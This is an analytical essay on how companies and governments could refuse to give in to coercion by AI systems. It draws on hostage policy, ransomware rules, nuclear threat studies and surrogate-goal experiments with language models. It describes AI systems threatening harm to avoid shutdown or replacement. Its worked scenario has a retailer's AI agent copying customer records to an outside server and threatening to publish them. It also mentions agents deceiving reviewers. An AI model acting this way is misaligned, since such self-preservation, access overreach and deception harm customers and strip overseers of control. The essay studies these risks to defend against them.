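If Boston had been destroyed, the loss might have been $100 billion, an invented and probably low figure. Paying $200,000 would then have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in 500,000, ignoring the encouragement to other extortionists. The FBI avoided that choice by pretending to concede. This may work once against an extortionist who has to collect a bag, but an AI system that demands computing power can tell immediately whether it has received any.

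The government then set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST) to find nuclear devices and help deal with extortion. Estimating p was part of the difficulty. *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985) lists among the "thorniest problems" deciding whether a threat is credible enough to send the team.

Even 100 hoaxes in a row are consistent with a 3 percent chance that the next threat is real, well above the 1 percent at which conceding became the better choice in the example. Investigators therefore have to examine each threat for signs that its author could carry it out. With an AI system, they could check whether it has access to the equipment it threatens to damage.

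Finding a real device doesn't necessarily end the danger. A few years after NEST was created, a conventional bomb at Harvey's casino proved too sophisticated for the bomb squads of the day to diagnose and disarm (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). NEST's leaders began to imagine a nuclear bomb with similar defences.

### Nuclear threats between states

Governments with nuclear weapons don't seem to win more concessions than other governments. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded in ten cases, or 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other challengers. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically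 significant difference after controlling for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors.

Their explanation is that carrying out a nuclear threat would do the challenger too much harm. A nuclear attack could destroy the territory in dispute and would probably bring sanctions and isolation. The challenger's own survival is rarely at stake, so the target doesn't believe the challenger would accept those consequences. In the formula, L is enormous but p is close to zero. North Korea in 1968 and Iran in 1979 both refused American demands to release hostages, though neither had nuclear weapons.

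*Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser 2024) points out that most of these threats did not explicitly involve nuclear weapons. It lists ten real nuclear threats of this kind since 1945 and describes three of them as plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. The resulting success rate of 30 percent is higher than 20 percent, but with only ten cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

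Downes and Glaser mainly object that most studies take too little account of how states choose which crises to enter. A government that would give in to a nuclear threat may concede before anyone makes one, so the governments that stay in a crisis tend to be unusually determined. Sechser and Fuhrmann had checked for a related bias, that nuclear powers might make harder demands, and found the opposite. Only 51 percent of nuclear powers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* added that states build nuclear weapons because they are ambitious or in danger, which may itself affect how their threats turn out.

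The political scientist Matthew Kroenig, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, defended his finding that the side with more nuclear weapons tends to win crises. But Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. His finding may therefore be correct about crises but provide little evidence about extortion.

This evidence offers limited reassurance about AI systems. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats can be credible when a state is defending its own survival. An AI system trying to avoid deletion is in a similar position, and it has no trading partners or allies to lose. Downes and Glaser expect nuclear superiority to matter most when the threat surprises the target, because the target had no chance to avoid the crisis. A company might likewise not learn that its AI system can reach the power grid until the system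 threatens to shut the grid down.

### Giving an agent something harmless to protect

If a victim refuses and the coercer carries out the threat, both may be worse off. One proposal is meant to make that outcome less damaging rather than to make threats rarer. The owner of an AI agent gives it a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the owner doesn't care about, in the hope that coercers will threaten that goal instead of something the owner values.

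In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears for her life, makes herself care as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her, and if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

Alice should be as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one. If she gave in more readily, she would attract more extortion. If she gave in less readily, the extortionist would have reason to threaten her life instead, or to punish her for changing her goals. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't make concessions less likely, and Baumann presents it as something to combine with other defences. A commitment never to concede, by contrast, makes extortionists worse off, and could set off the kind of commitment race Kokotajlo describes.

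Suppose an agent refuses 40 percent of threats, the coercer always follows through, L is 1,000 and D is 1. The agent's owner then loses an average of 400.6 per threat. If every coercer switches to threatening the surrogate goal, the average loss falls to 0.6. If one in ten keeps threatening the real goal, it is 40.6. That is much better than 400.6, but almost all of it is still the harm the owner wanted to avoid.

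Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off, and someone better off, however the parties would have behaved without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which each driver's payoff from a crash is −9. The drivers agree in advance to write down their moves instead of making them. If both write "dare", they crash five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve, so each averages −2. With some payments between them, the other outcomes are also at least as good for both drivers as before. The payoffs keep the same pattern, so the drivers have the same reasons to dare or swerve, and they don't need to agree on who would have won.

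Both sides have to make binding commitments, which is easier to imagine between two companies' agents than between a company and a hostile system. A surrogate goal needs no formal agreement, but it works only if the coercer believes the target really has that goal.

### Tests with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) report what they believe are the first experiments on surrogate goals. They wanted language models to weigh a coercer burning its own money as heavily as the coercer spending the same amount to hurt the models' users.

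They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tries to sell a restaurant owner a listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spend a sum of money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. A model with the surrogate goal should give in to the first two threats equally often and ignore the third.

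The simplest method was to explain the goal in the prompt. Another was to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on examples in which it responded to the threat to burn money as it would to the real one. A third method had three steps. The model decided whether it faced a surrogate threat, rewrote it as the corresponding real threat, and responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. There, the model could not see that the original threat was harmless, and so could not become less willing to give in for that reason, as it otherwise might have. The last method also used three steps, but a specially trained model did the rewriting.

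For each scenario, the researchers used 20 responses to compare how often the altered model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the real one. Their main measure was the average squared difference across scenarios. They also tested the models in 1,216 situations that involved no threat but in which money might burn, for example in a bush fire, to see whether the new goal affected ordinary decisions.

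| Method | Match between surrogate and real threats | Typical change in ordinary decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone, with written reasoning | Much worse than the others | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. The prompt alone made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores.

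These models are now old, and the researchers had to adjust their instructions to make the test informative. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing, whereas a real target might call the police or publicly rebut the rumours.

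A larger gap is that the experiments included no coercer. They show that an agent can learn to treat the two threats alike, but not that a coercer would choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would come closer to testing the coercer's choice.

Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* why a coercer might not switch to threatening the surrogate goal. People usually infer what an agent cares about from its behaviour. An agent that tries to stop money burning only when someone threatens to do it will seem not to care about it. The three-step method's small side effects benefit the owner, but they also make the goal harder to believe. The coercer may also know that the real harm would be easier to carry out than the owner supposes. The owner could make the surrogate goal a more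 tempting target, but would then have to expect extortion to succeed more often.

A human institution would find this harder. Hospital directors can't make themselves care about burned money as much as they care about patients, and a coercer would expect them to refuse once they realised that nobody would get hurt. They could adopt a rule requiring them to pay anyway, but they could also repeal it. A developer can build the surrogate goal into an agent from the start, and a coercer might verify it by inspecting the agent or simulating its responses. But this protects the hospital only when the coercer is dealing with the agent, because a coercive AI system that wrote to the directors would have no reason to threaten the surrogate goal.

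### Having less to lose

People can also reduce the harm a coercer can do. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after an attack. If it separates its systems, an AI that runs one ward can't disrupt the others. If it limits each system's access, fewer of them can do serious damage. The table shows how far L must fall for refusing to be better than conceding when D is 1, G is 9 and there is no risk after a concession.

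| Chance of harm after refusing | Refuse if the harm is below this and would end all later dealings | Refuse if the harm is below this and the victim would recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,991 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 991 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 91 | 100 |
| 50% | 11 | 20 |
| 100% | 1 | 10 |

If precautions cut the worst outcome from 1,000 to 80, refusing becomes better than conceding even when there is a 10 percent chance of harm. Making the harm recoverable also helps, especially when the coercer is almost certain to carry out the threat, because the victim survives to benefit from having refused. These precautions make the hospital's refusal more believable without any promise from its directors. They also limit the damage from an AI system that attacks without making a demand.

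Separation works only if the systems can't coordinate. Ten systems that can each do 100 units of harm are a smaller threat than one that can do 1,000, unless they act together, as the supposedly isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Separation and limited access also make AI systems less useful. A system that balances supply across a whole power grid needs to see all of it, so a company may accept the risk for the sake of efficiency.

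Backups can restore files, but they can't make a leaked secret private again or bring back people killed in an attack. They also have to be out of the coercer's reach, and a restored system may still be open to attack, as OpenAI found with its internal software store.

A company's internal precautions also don't protect people from a system that has escaped the company's control. If such a system threatened to release a dangerous pathogen, most of the people at risk would never have given it access to anything. They might reduce the harm with vaccines or protective equipment, but probably not enough to make refusing safe. The authorities would then have to lower p by finding and disabling the system before it could act, much as NEST was supposed to find and disable a hidden bomb.

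## What a policy of refusing to negotiate with AI would require

A staff handbook rule that says only "we never give in to threats from AI systems" would be of little use to an employee who received such a threat, because he still wouldn't know what counts as one, whether he may reply or whom to tell. A workable policy would have to settle at least eight points in advance, each mainly addressing one of the four differences between an AI coercer and a kidnapper.

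| Requirement | Difference it answers |
|---|---|
| A definition of the threats covered | What the coercer wants: it may not be cash |
| A way to tell whether a person is behind the threat | Punishment: courts can punish a person |
| A decision on whom the policy binds | What the coercer wants: often only a few people can grant it |
| A rule on talking | What the coercer wants: a refused threat may still win it time or information |
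| A way to find secret concessions | Repetition: later coercers may learn who gave in |
| A way to share the losses of those who refuse | Repetition: one victim bears the loss and others benefit |
| Removal or retraining of the system | Punishment: the system may not fear a penalty |
| A rule for catastrophic threats | Irreversible harm |

Rules on kidnapping and ransomware offer evidence on most of these points. Governments wrote those rules for human criminals, so any lesson for AI systems is an inference.

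### Three regimes to learn from

American hostage policy binds only the federal government. In June 2015 President Obama announced that the United States would not prosecute families for paying ransom. Jenkins says Obama was confirming existing policy, under which the government would neither pay ransom nor prosecute families who did, though some reporters took the announcement for a change. Their confusion was understandable, since officials had warned at least two families of hostages in Syria that they could face prosecution. Briggs says the official review behind the 2015 changes left out the question of ransom and recommended more support for families.

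Britain plans to go further. The Cabinet Office's press release of 3 December 2026, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, says the government will ban ransomware payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Other companies could still pay. Medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours and tell the authorities if they paid, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. The government intends to put the measures in its National Security Bill, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that it gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban.

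Australia lets victims pay ransoms but requires many of them to report the payments. The Department of Home Affairs' *Mandatory ransomware and cyber extortion payment reporting* explains that since 30 May 2025, businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million, and those responsible for certain critical infrastructure, have had to report any payment within 72 hours. The department spent the first months mainly educating businesses and moved to more active enforcement in January 2026.

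### Which threats the policy covers

A rule against paying ransom would not stop a manager from cancelling a shutdown when an AI system threatens them. Australia defines payment more broadly, to include gifts, services and other benefits given to an extortionist.

But the Australian duty applies only when there has been a "cyber security incident", which the law firm Maddocks explains as unauthorised access to data or unauthorised interference with a computer or its communications. An AI agent that threatens to leak records it has permission to read may not have caused such an incident yet. The rules that the Australian Government (2025) issued under the law also describe the recipient of a payment as "an entity that is seeking to benefit", which fits a gang better than software. A policy for AI systems should therefore define a threat by its demand and the harm it threatens, regardless of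 how the system got its access. The policy would not cover offers, and someone other than the person who received the message should decide borderline cases.

The policy should also cover concessions of any size. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) cites one organisation's warning, made during the consultation, that criminals would set their demands just below any threshold and attack more often. This risk is greater with an AI system that can write thousands of threats a day. If a company allowed concessions worth less than $1,000, such a system could ask for $999 each time.

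### Who is making the threat

Hostage negotiators first have to find out who holds the hostage, because, as Briggs notes, other people may claim to have him in order to intercept the ransom. During the Lebanon kidnappings of the 1980s, two con artists persuaded the Church of England to make a down payment. Criminal gangs have also posed as terrorists to increase their leverage.

A gang could pose as a company's own AI agent, and a person who had told an agent to make threats could claim that it acted alone. Investigators would need the agent's activity records, its instructions and a list of everyone who could change them. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer showed that even a good activity record may not establish who was responsible.

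Staff can't wait to find out whether a threat comes from a person or from an AI system acting alone, so the policy should require them to refuse in both cases. If the company conceded to AI systems but not to people, people would pretend to be AI systems. What happens next depends on the source, because the police can arrest a person, whereas an agent that acted alone needs retraining or removal. Until the company knows the source, it should involve the police and also retrain or remove the agent.

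### Whom the policy binds

A rule against concessions that binds only some of the possible payers can lead kidnappers to target the others, as happened in Argentina in the 1970s. After the government took a hard line on the first political kidnappings, the urban guerrillas turned to companies. They first demanded that companies pay for food for the poor or other good causes, and later demanded cash. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies withdrew their expatriate staff, the kidnappers took local employees, and the companies felt equally obliged to negotiate for them. According to Jenkins, this went on until the military destroyed the guerrilla groups in the "dirty war", a brutal campaign against all opposition.

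Jenkins says only that the government's line "may have" diverted the kidnappers, who might have discovered anyway that companies were richer targets. Still, the British plan has the same weakness, because a gang that can't collect from a hospital can attack a private company. The ban also covers too few victims to change the whole trade. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports on a workshop of security specialists and officials, some of whom thought that Britain probably had a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. If its share is 5 percent and 28 percent of victims pay in every country, a refusal by every British victim would lower the worldwide payment rate only to 26.6 percent.

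Gaps in who the policy binds may do less damage when an AI system wants to avoid being shut down, because binding its developer and the company using it would cover nearly everyone who could cancel the shutdown. If the system wanted money or computing power, the policy would need to bind many more companies and the states that regulate them. One government could also refuse publicly while another conceded on its behalf, a familiar pattern in American hostage cases.

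Displacement can also happen inside a company. An agent that expects the board to refuse may instead write to the engineer who manages the servers. Respondents to the British consultation warned of a similar loophole, in which attackers could target key employees personally if the rules left out individuals. The policy should therefore bind every employee, and cancelling a shutdown or granting new access should require a second person's approval so that no one can concede alone.

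### Talking without conceding

Officials in Washington have long argued over the difference between no concessions, no negotiation and no communication. A no-concessions rule allows staff to discuss terms but not to give anything. A no-negotiation rule allows them to exchange information but not to discuss terms. A no-communication rule bars them from communicating at all.

The United States has often refused to concede while continuing to talk. In 1973 it sent a senior diplomat to Khartoum even though it would not release Robert Kennedy's killer. In 1971, guerrillas in Turkey kidnapped four American airmen and demanded $400,000 and the broadcast of a manifesto. Turkey refused to pay, and American officials used the press to reach the kidnappers indirectly. The kidnappers freed the airmen and fled because they feared the authorities were about to surround them. But Turkey had been willing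 to broadcast a summary of the manifesto, which shows how easily communication can become a small concession.

Talking can also help the police. In kidnappings inside the United States, the FBI uses what it learns during a ransom exchange to help catch suspects, according to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014). A conversation with an AI system might reveal what the system has copied and whether other systems are involved.

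A coercive AI system may gain more from a conversation than the staff do. It can learn who makes decisions, or keep people talking while it copies more data. It may also persuade staff without threatening them, since the agents that Smith and colleagues tested gained far more by deceiving reviewers than by coercing them. The safest rule is probably to forbid negotiation but allow limited communication. One trained person with no power to grant the demand would ask factual questions, while colleagues removed the system's access without waiting for the answers.

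RUSI's *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* argues that accredited specialists should advise ransomware victims on alternatives to paying, and negotiate better terms if payment is reasonable. Under a no-concessions policy, such specialists would only advise on alternatives.

The policy must also specify whether staff may lie to an AI system. Pretending to concede might give them more time, as the FBI's bag of fake money did in Boston. But a company that also pays AI systems to disclose problems needs them to believe its promises. If later systems can read about the trick, the loss of trust could outweigh the benefit of the delay.

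### Finding secret concessions

The Cabinet Office thinks significant ransomware cases go unreported each year, and heavy penalties could increase their number. In the British consultation, 44 percent of respondents considered civil penalties appropriate for breaking the payment ban and 31 percent considered criminal penalties appropriate, but some warned that penalties would lead victims to pay in secret.

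Australia tries to make businesses less afraid to report payments to extortionists. With some exceptions, courts can't use a payment report as evidence against the business that made it. The business must describe any communications and negotiations with the extortionist, and must report payments that others make on its behalf once it knows of them. Failure to report can lead to a civil penalty.

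The Australian system doesn't show what share of victims pay, which matters for a policy of refusal. The Department of Home Affairs says a business that receives a demand and refuses doesn't have to report anything, so the government counts payments but not threats. Forty reported payments could come from 50 victims, a payment rate of 80 percent, or from 4,000, a rate of 1 percent. The British plan would come closer to measuring the rate for medium and large companies, because it would require them to report attacks as well as payments.

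A company should record every threat from an AI system, including those it does not give in to. It should also record any change to a planned shutdown, retraining or limit on access, since any such change could be a concession. A second person would approve the reason for each change, and an auditor could later compare the changes with the system's messages.

Employees whom a system threatens to expose will be the least willing to report the threat. The company could let them report it without revealing the secret, and promise not to discipline them for anything the system has found except serious wrongdoing. That might persuade an executive who is having an affair to come forward, but probably not one who has committed fraud.

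### Paying for refusal

Companies could share the cost of refusing. In the earlier example, refusing cost the victim 5 and conceding cost 1. If 100 companies each paid 0.04 a year into a fund, and one of them was threatened each year, the fund could give that company 4 if it refused. Refusing would then cost it no more than conceding. The fund would cover only losses from refusal, and it could exclude companies that had ignored basic security.

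Nearly four-fifths of respondents to the British consultation thought tailored support after an attack would help organisations comply with a ban. The government has promised £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and respond to incidents. But its announcement includes no compensation for a hospital or council that obeys the ban and loses weeks of work.

Money also has to reach the people who bear the loss, although no fund can compensate someone who dies. If an AI system publishes medical records, patients may suffer more than the hospital, so a fund that paid only the hospital would make it easier for the hospital's directors to refuse but wouldn't help the patients.

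### What happens to the system

A company should revoke an AI system's access the same day the system makes a threat, whatever else the company decides about sanctions, because removal works whether or not penalties deter the system. The company should keep the system's records, which may show why it made the threat and whether other copies are likely to make one.

Often only the developer can retrain the model or warn other customers, so its contract with the company using the system should require the company to report threats and the developer to investigate them. The company also needs a way to operate without the system. If it can't manage that for a week, managers will be tempted to decide that a threatening message was not really a threat.

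If suspension is automatic, a competitor could fake a threat to get a useful system switched off. The company can restore access if it finds that the system didn't write the threat, but people who don't depend on the system should make that judgement.

### When refusal could be catastrophic

Respondents to the British consultation were almost evenly divided over exceptions, with 43 percent for and 40 percent against. Those in favor mostly worried about critical services, national security and threats to life. One suggested tight regulation and high-level approval for any exception. In its December 2026 announcement, the government called the ban for critical infrastructure "outright" and mentioned no exceptions.

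How much an exception weakens deterrence depends on whom the policy is meant to deter. Suppose hospital directors under an absolute ban would still give in to 10 percent of threats to patients' lives, and a published exception would raise this to 50 percent. The exception would make threatening the hospital profitable for the kidnapper, who breaks even at a payment rate of 35 percent. But the coercer that faces no penalty breaks even at 5 percent, so it gains from threatening the hospital under either rule. An absolute ban would deter it only if the directors held firm more than 95 percent of the time.

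Leaving out an exception may therefore achieve little against an AI system that nobody can punish, and people could die if the directors obeyed. But a published exception would increase the reward for threatening lives, which would make access to dangerous equipment more valuable. The best compromise is probably a narrow exception granted by a public authority, not by the threatened organisation. The authority would first check whether the system could do the harm and whether conceding would reduce the risk. It could approve a short delay or another reversible step, but not give the system new access or control. For the exception to be usable, the authority would need to answer within hours, including at night and at weekends.

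### A threat from a company's own agent

An Australian furniture retailer with a turnover of A$20 million uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. The agent can read 200,000 customer records, and the company plans to replace it at noon on Friday. On Tuesday morning it emails the operations manager, threatening to publish the records unless he cancels the replacement. It also says that the new system will send refunds to the wrong customers.

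The company had good reason to expect the agent to keep the records private, so the message is a threat. Cancelling the replacement would be a concession even though no money is involved. The manager doesn't reply. The agent can read his email, so he phones the two people the company has chosen to handle threats.

They first cut off the agent's access to the records and to outgoing email, then check whether a person is behind the threat. The logs show that the agent wrote the message a minute after opening the replacement plan and nobody else had signed in to its account. It probably acted alone, but someone could have planted an instruction weeks earlier, so they also call the police.

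The logs also show that the agent copied 5,000 records to an outside server on Monday night. One of the two asks the agent whether there are other copies. It replies that it will answer once the company cancels the replacement, and she ends the conversation. The company asks the owner of the server to delete the records and warns the 5,000 customers.

Three of them are hiding from violent former partners and could be in danger if their addresses became public. The manager wants to cancel the replacement for their sake, but he can't do so alone. His colleague refers the question to the public authority, which has to decide whether this is a catastrophic threat. Meanwhile the company offers to pay for the three to move somewhere safe. Moving protects them better than a promise from the agent, which could still threaten them next month.

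The policy doesn't settle what to do if only the agent knows where another copy is. Investigators may want to keep it running past its scheduled shutdown on Friday, but more time was one of its demands. The company could instead shut it down on schedule and store it offline for them. Storage would reward the agent if it merely wanted to exist, but not if it wanted to keep working, and perhaps nobody knows which it wanted.

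The company also needs to respond to the warning about refunds. Someone with no say over the agent's future tests the new system and finds that the warning is correct. The company delays the new system until engineers have fixed it, and staff answer customers' emails in the meantime. The company still retires the old agent at noon on Friday. A second manager confirms this, and the company sends the records of the incident to the developer, which checks other copies of the model. If customers lose money because of the leak, the fund pays them.

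Because the company refused, Australian law doesn't require it to file a payment report, though it can voluntarily inform the National Cyber Security Coordinator. If the manager had secretly cancelled the replacement, the company might have had to report the cancellation as a non-monetary benefit within 72 hours of finding out, assuming the law treats an AI agent as an extorting entity.

### Objections

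An ordinary company can enforce such a policy without relying mainly on catching people afterward. For example, requiring two people to approve cancelling a shutdown makes it harder to concede in secret. Enforcement is harder when a founder controls the whole company and can overrule every safeguard, or when a multinational could concede through an office abroad, a problem that respondents also raised about the British ban. It is also harder when anyone could meet the demand, such as a demand for money from a private individual.

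Refusal can also harm victims. Briggs recounts that after the Islamic State captured around 20 Western hostages in Syria in 2013 and 2014, every government involved except the British and American ones paid, and the group killed British and American hostages. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT told Infosecurity Magazine that Britain's ransomware ban could criminalise desperate victims or leave those who obey it facing long and costly disruption.

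For kidnappings, Jenkins would let families pay while the government refuses and pursues the kidnappers. He has worked on cases that ended in a ransom and sees no contradiction between that and the government's refusal. But this approach relies on someone catching the kidnappers. If nobody can stop an AI system, private concessions may help it keep operating. A fairer policy would penalise organisations rather than frightened individuals for conceding, and would compensate people harmed by refusal. Even then, a patient put at risk by a refusal might reasonably object that she never agreed to bear that risk.

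A third objection is that a system might have a legitimate complaint. The retailer handled one such case by acting on the warning about refunds without rewarding the threat. Companies should also give every system a way to report problems before it makes a threat, and should investigate even inconvenient reports. That works for complaints about customers or safety, but not for a system's complaint that the company should not replace it. If AI systems can have a fair claim to continue, somebody has to hear that claim separately, perhaps at the kind of hearing some supporters of AI rights propose. A system that had made a threat could still have its claim heard, but the threat should not count in its favour.
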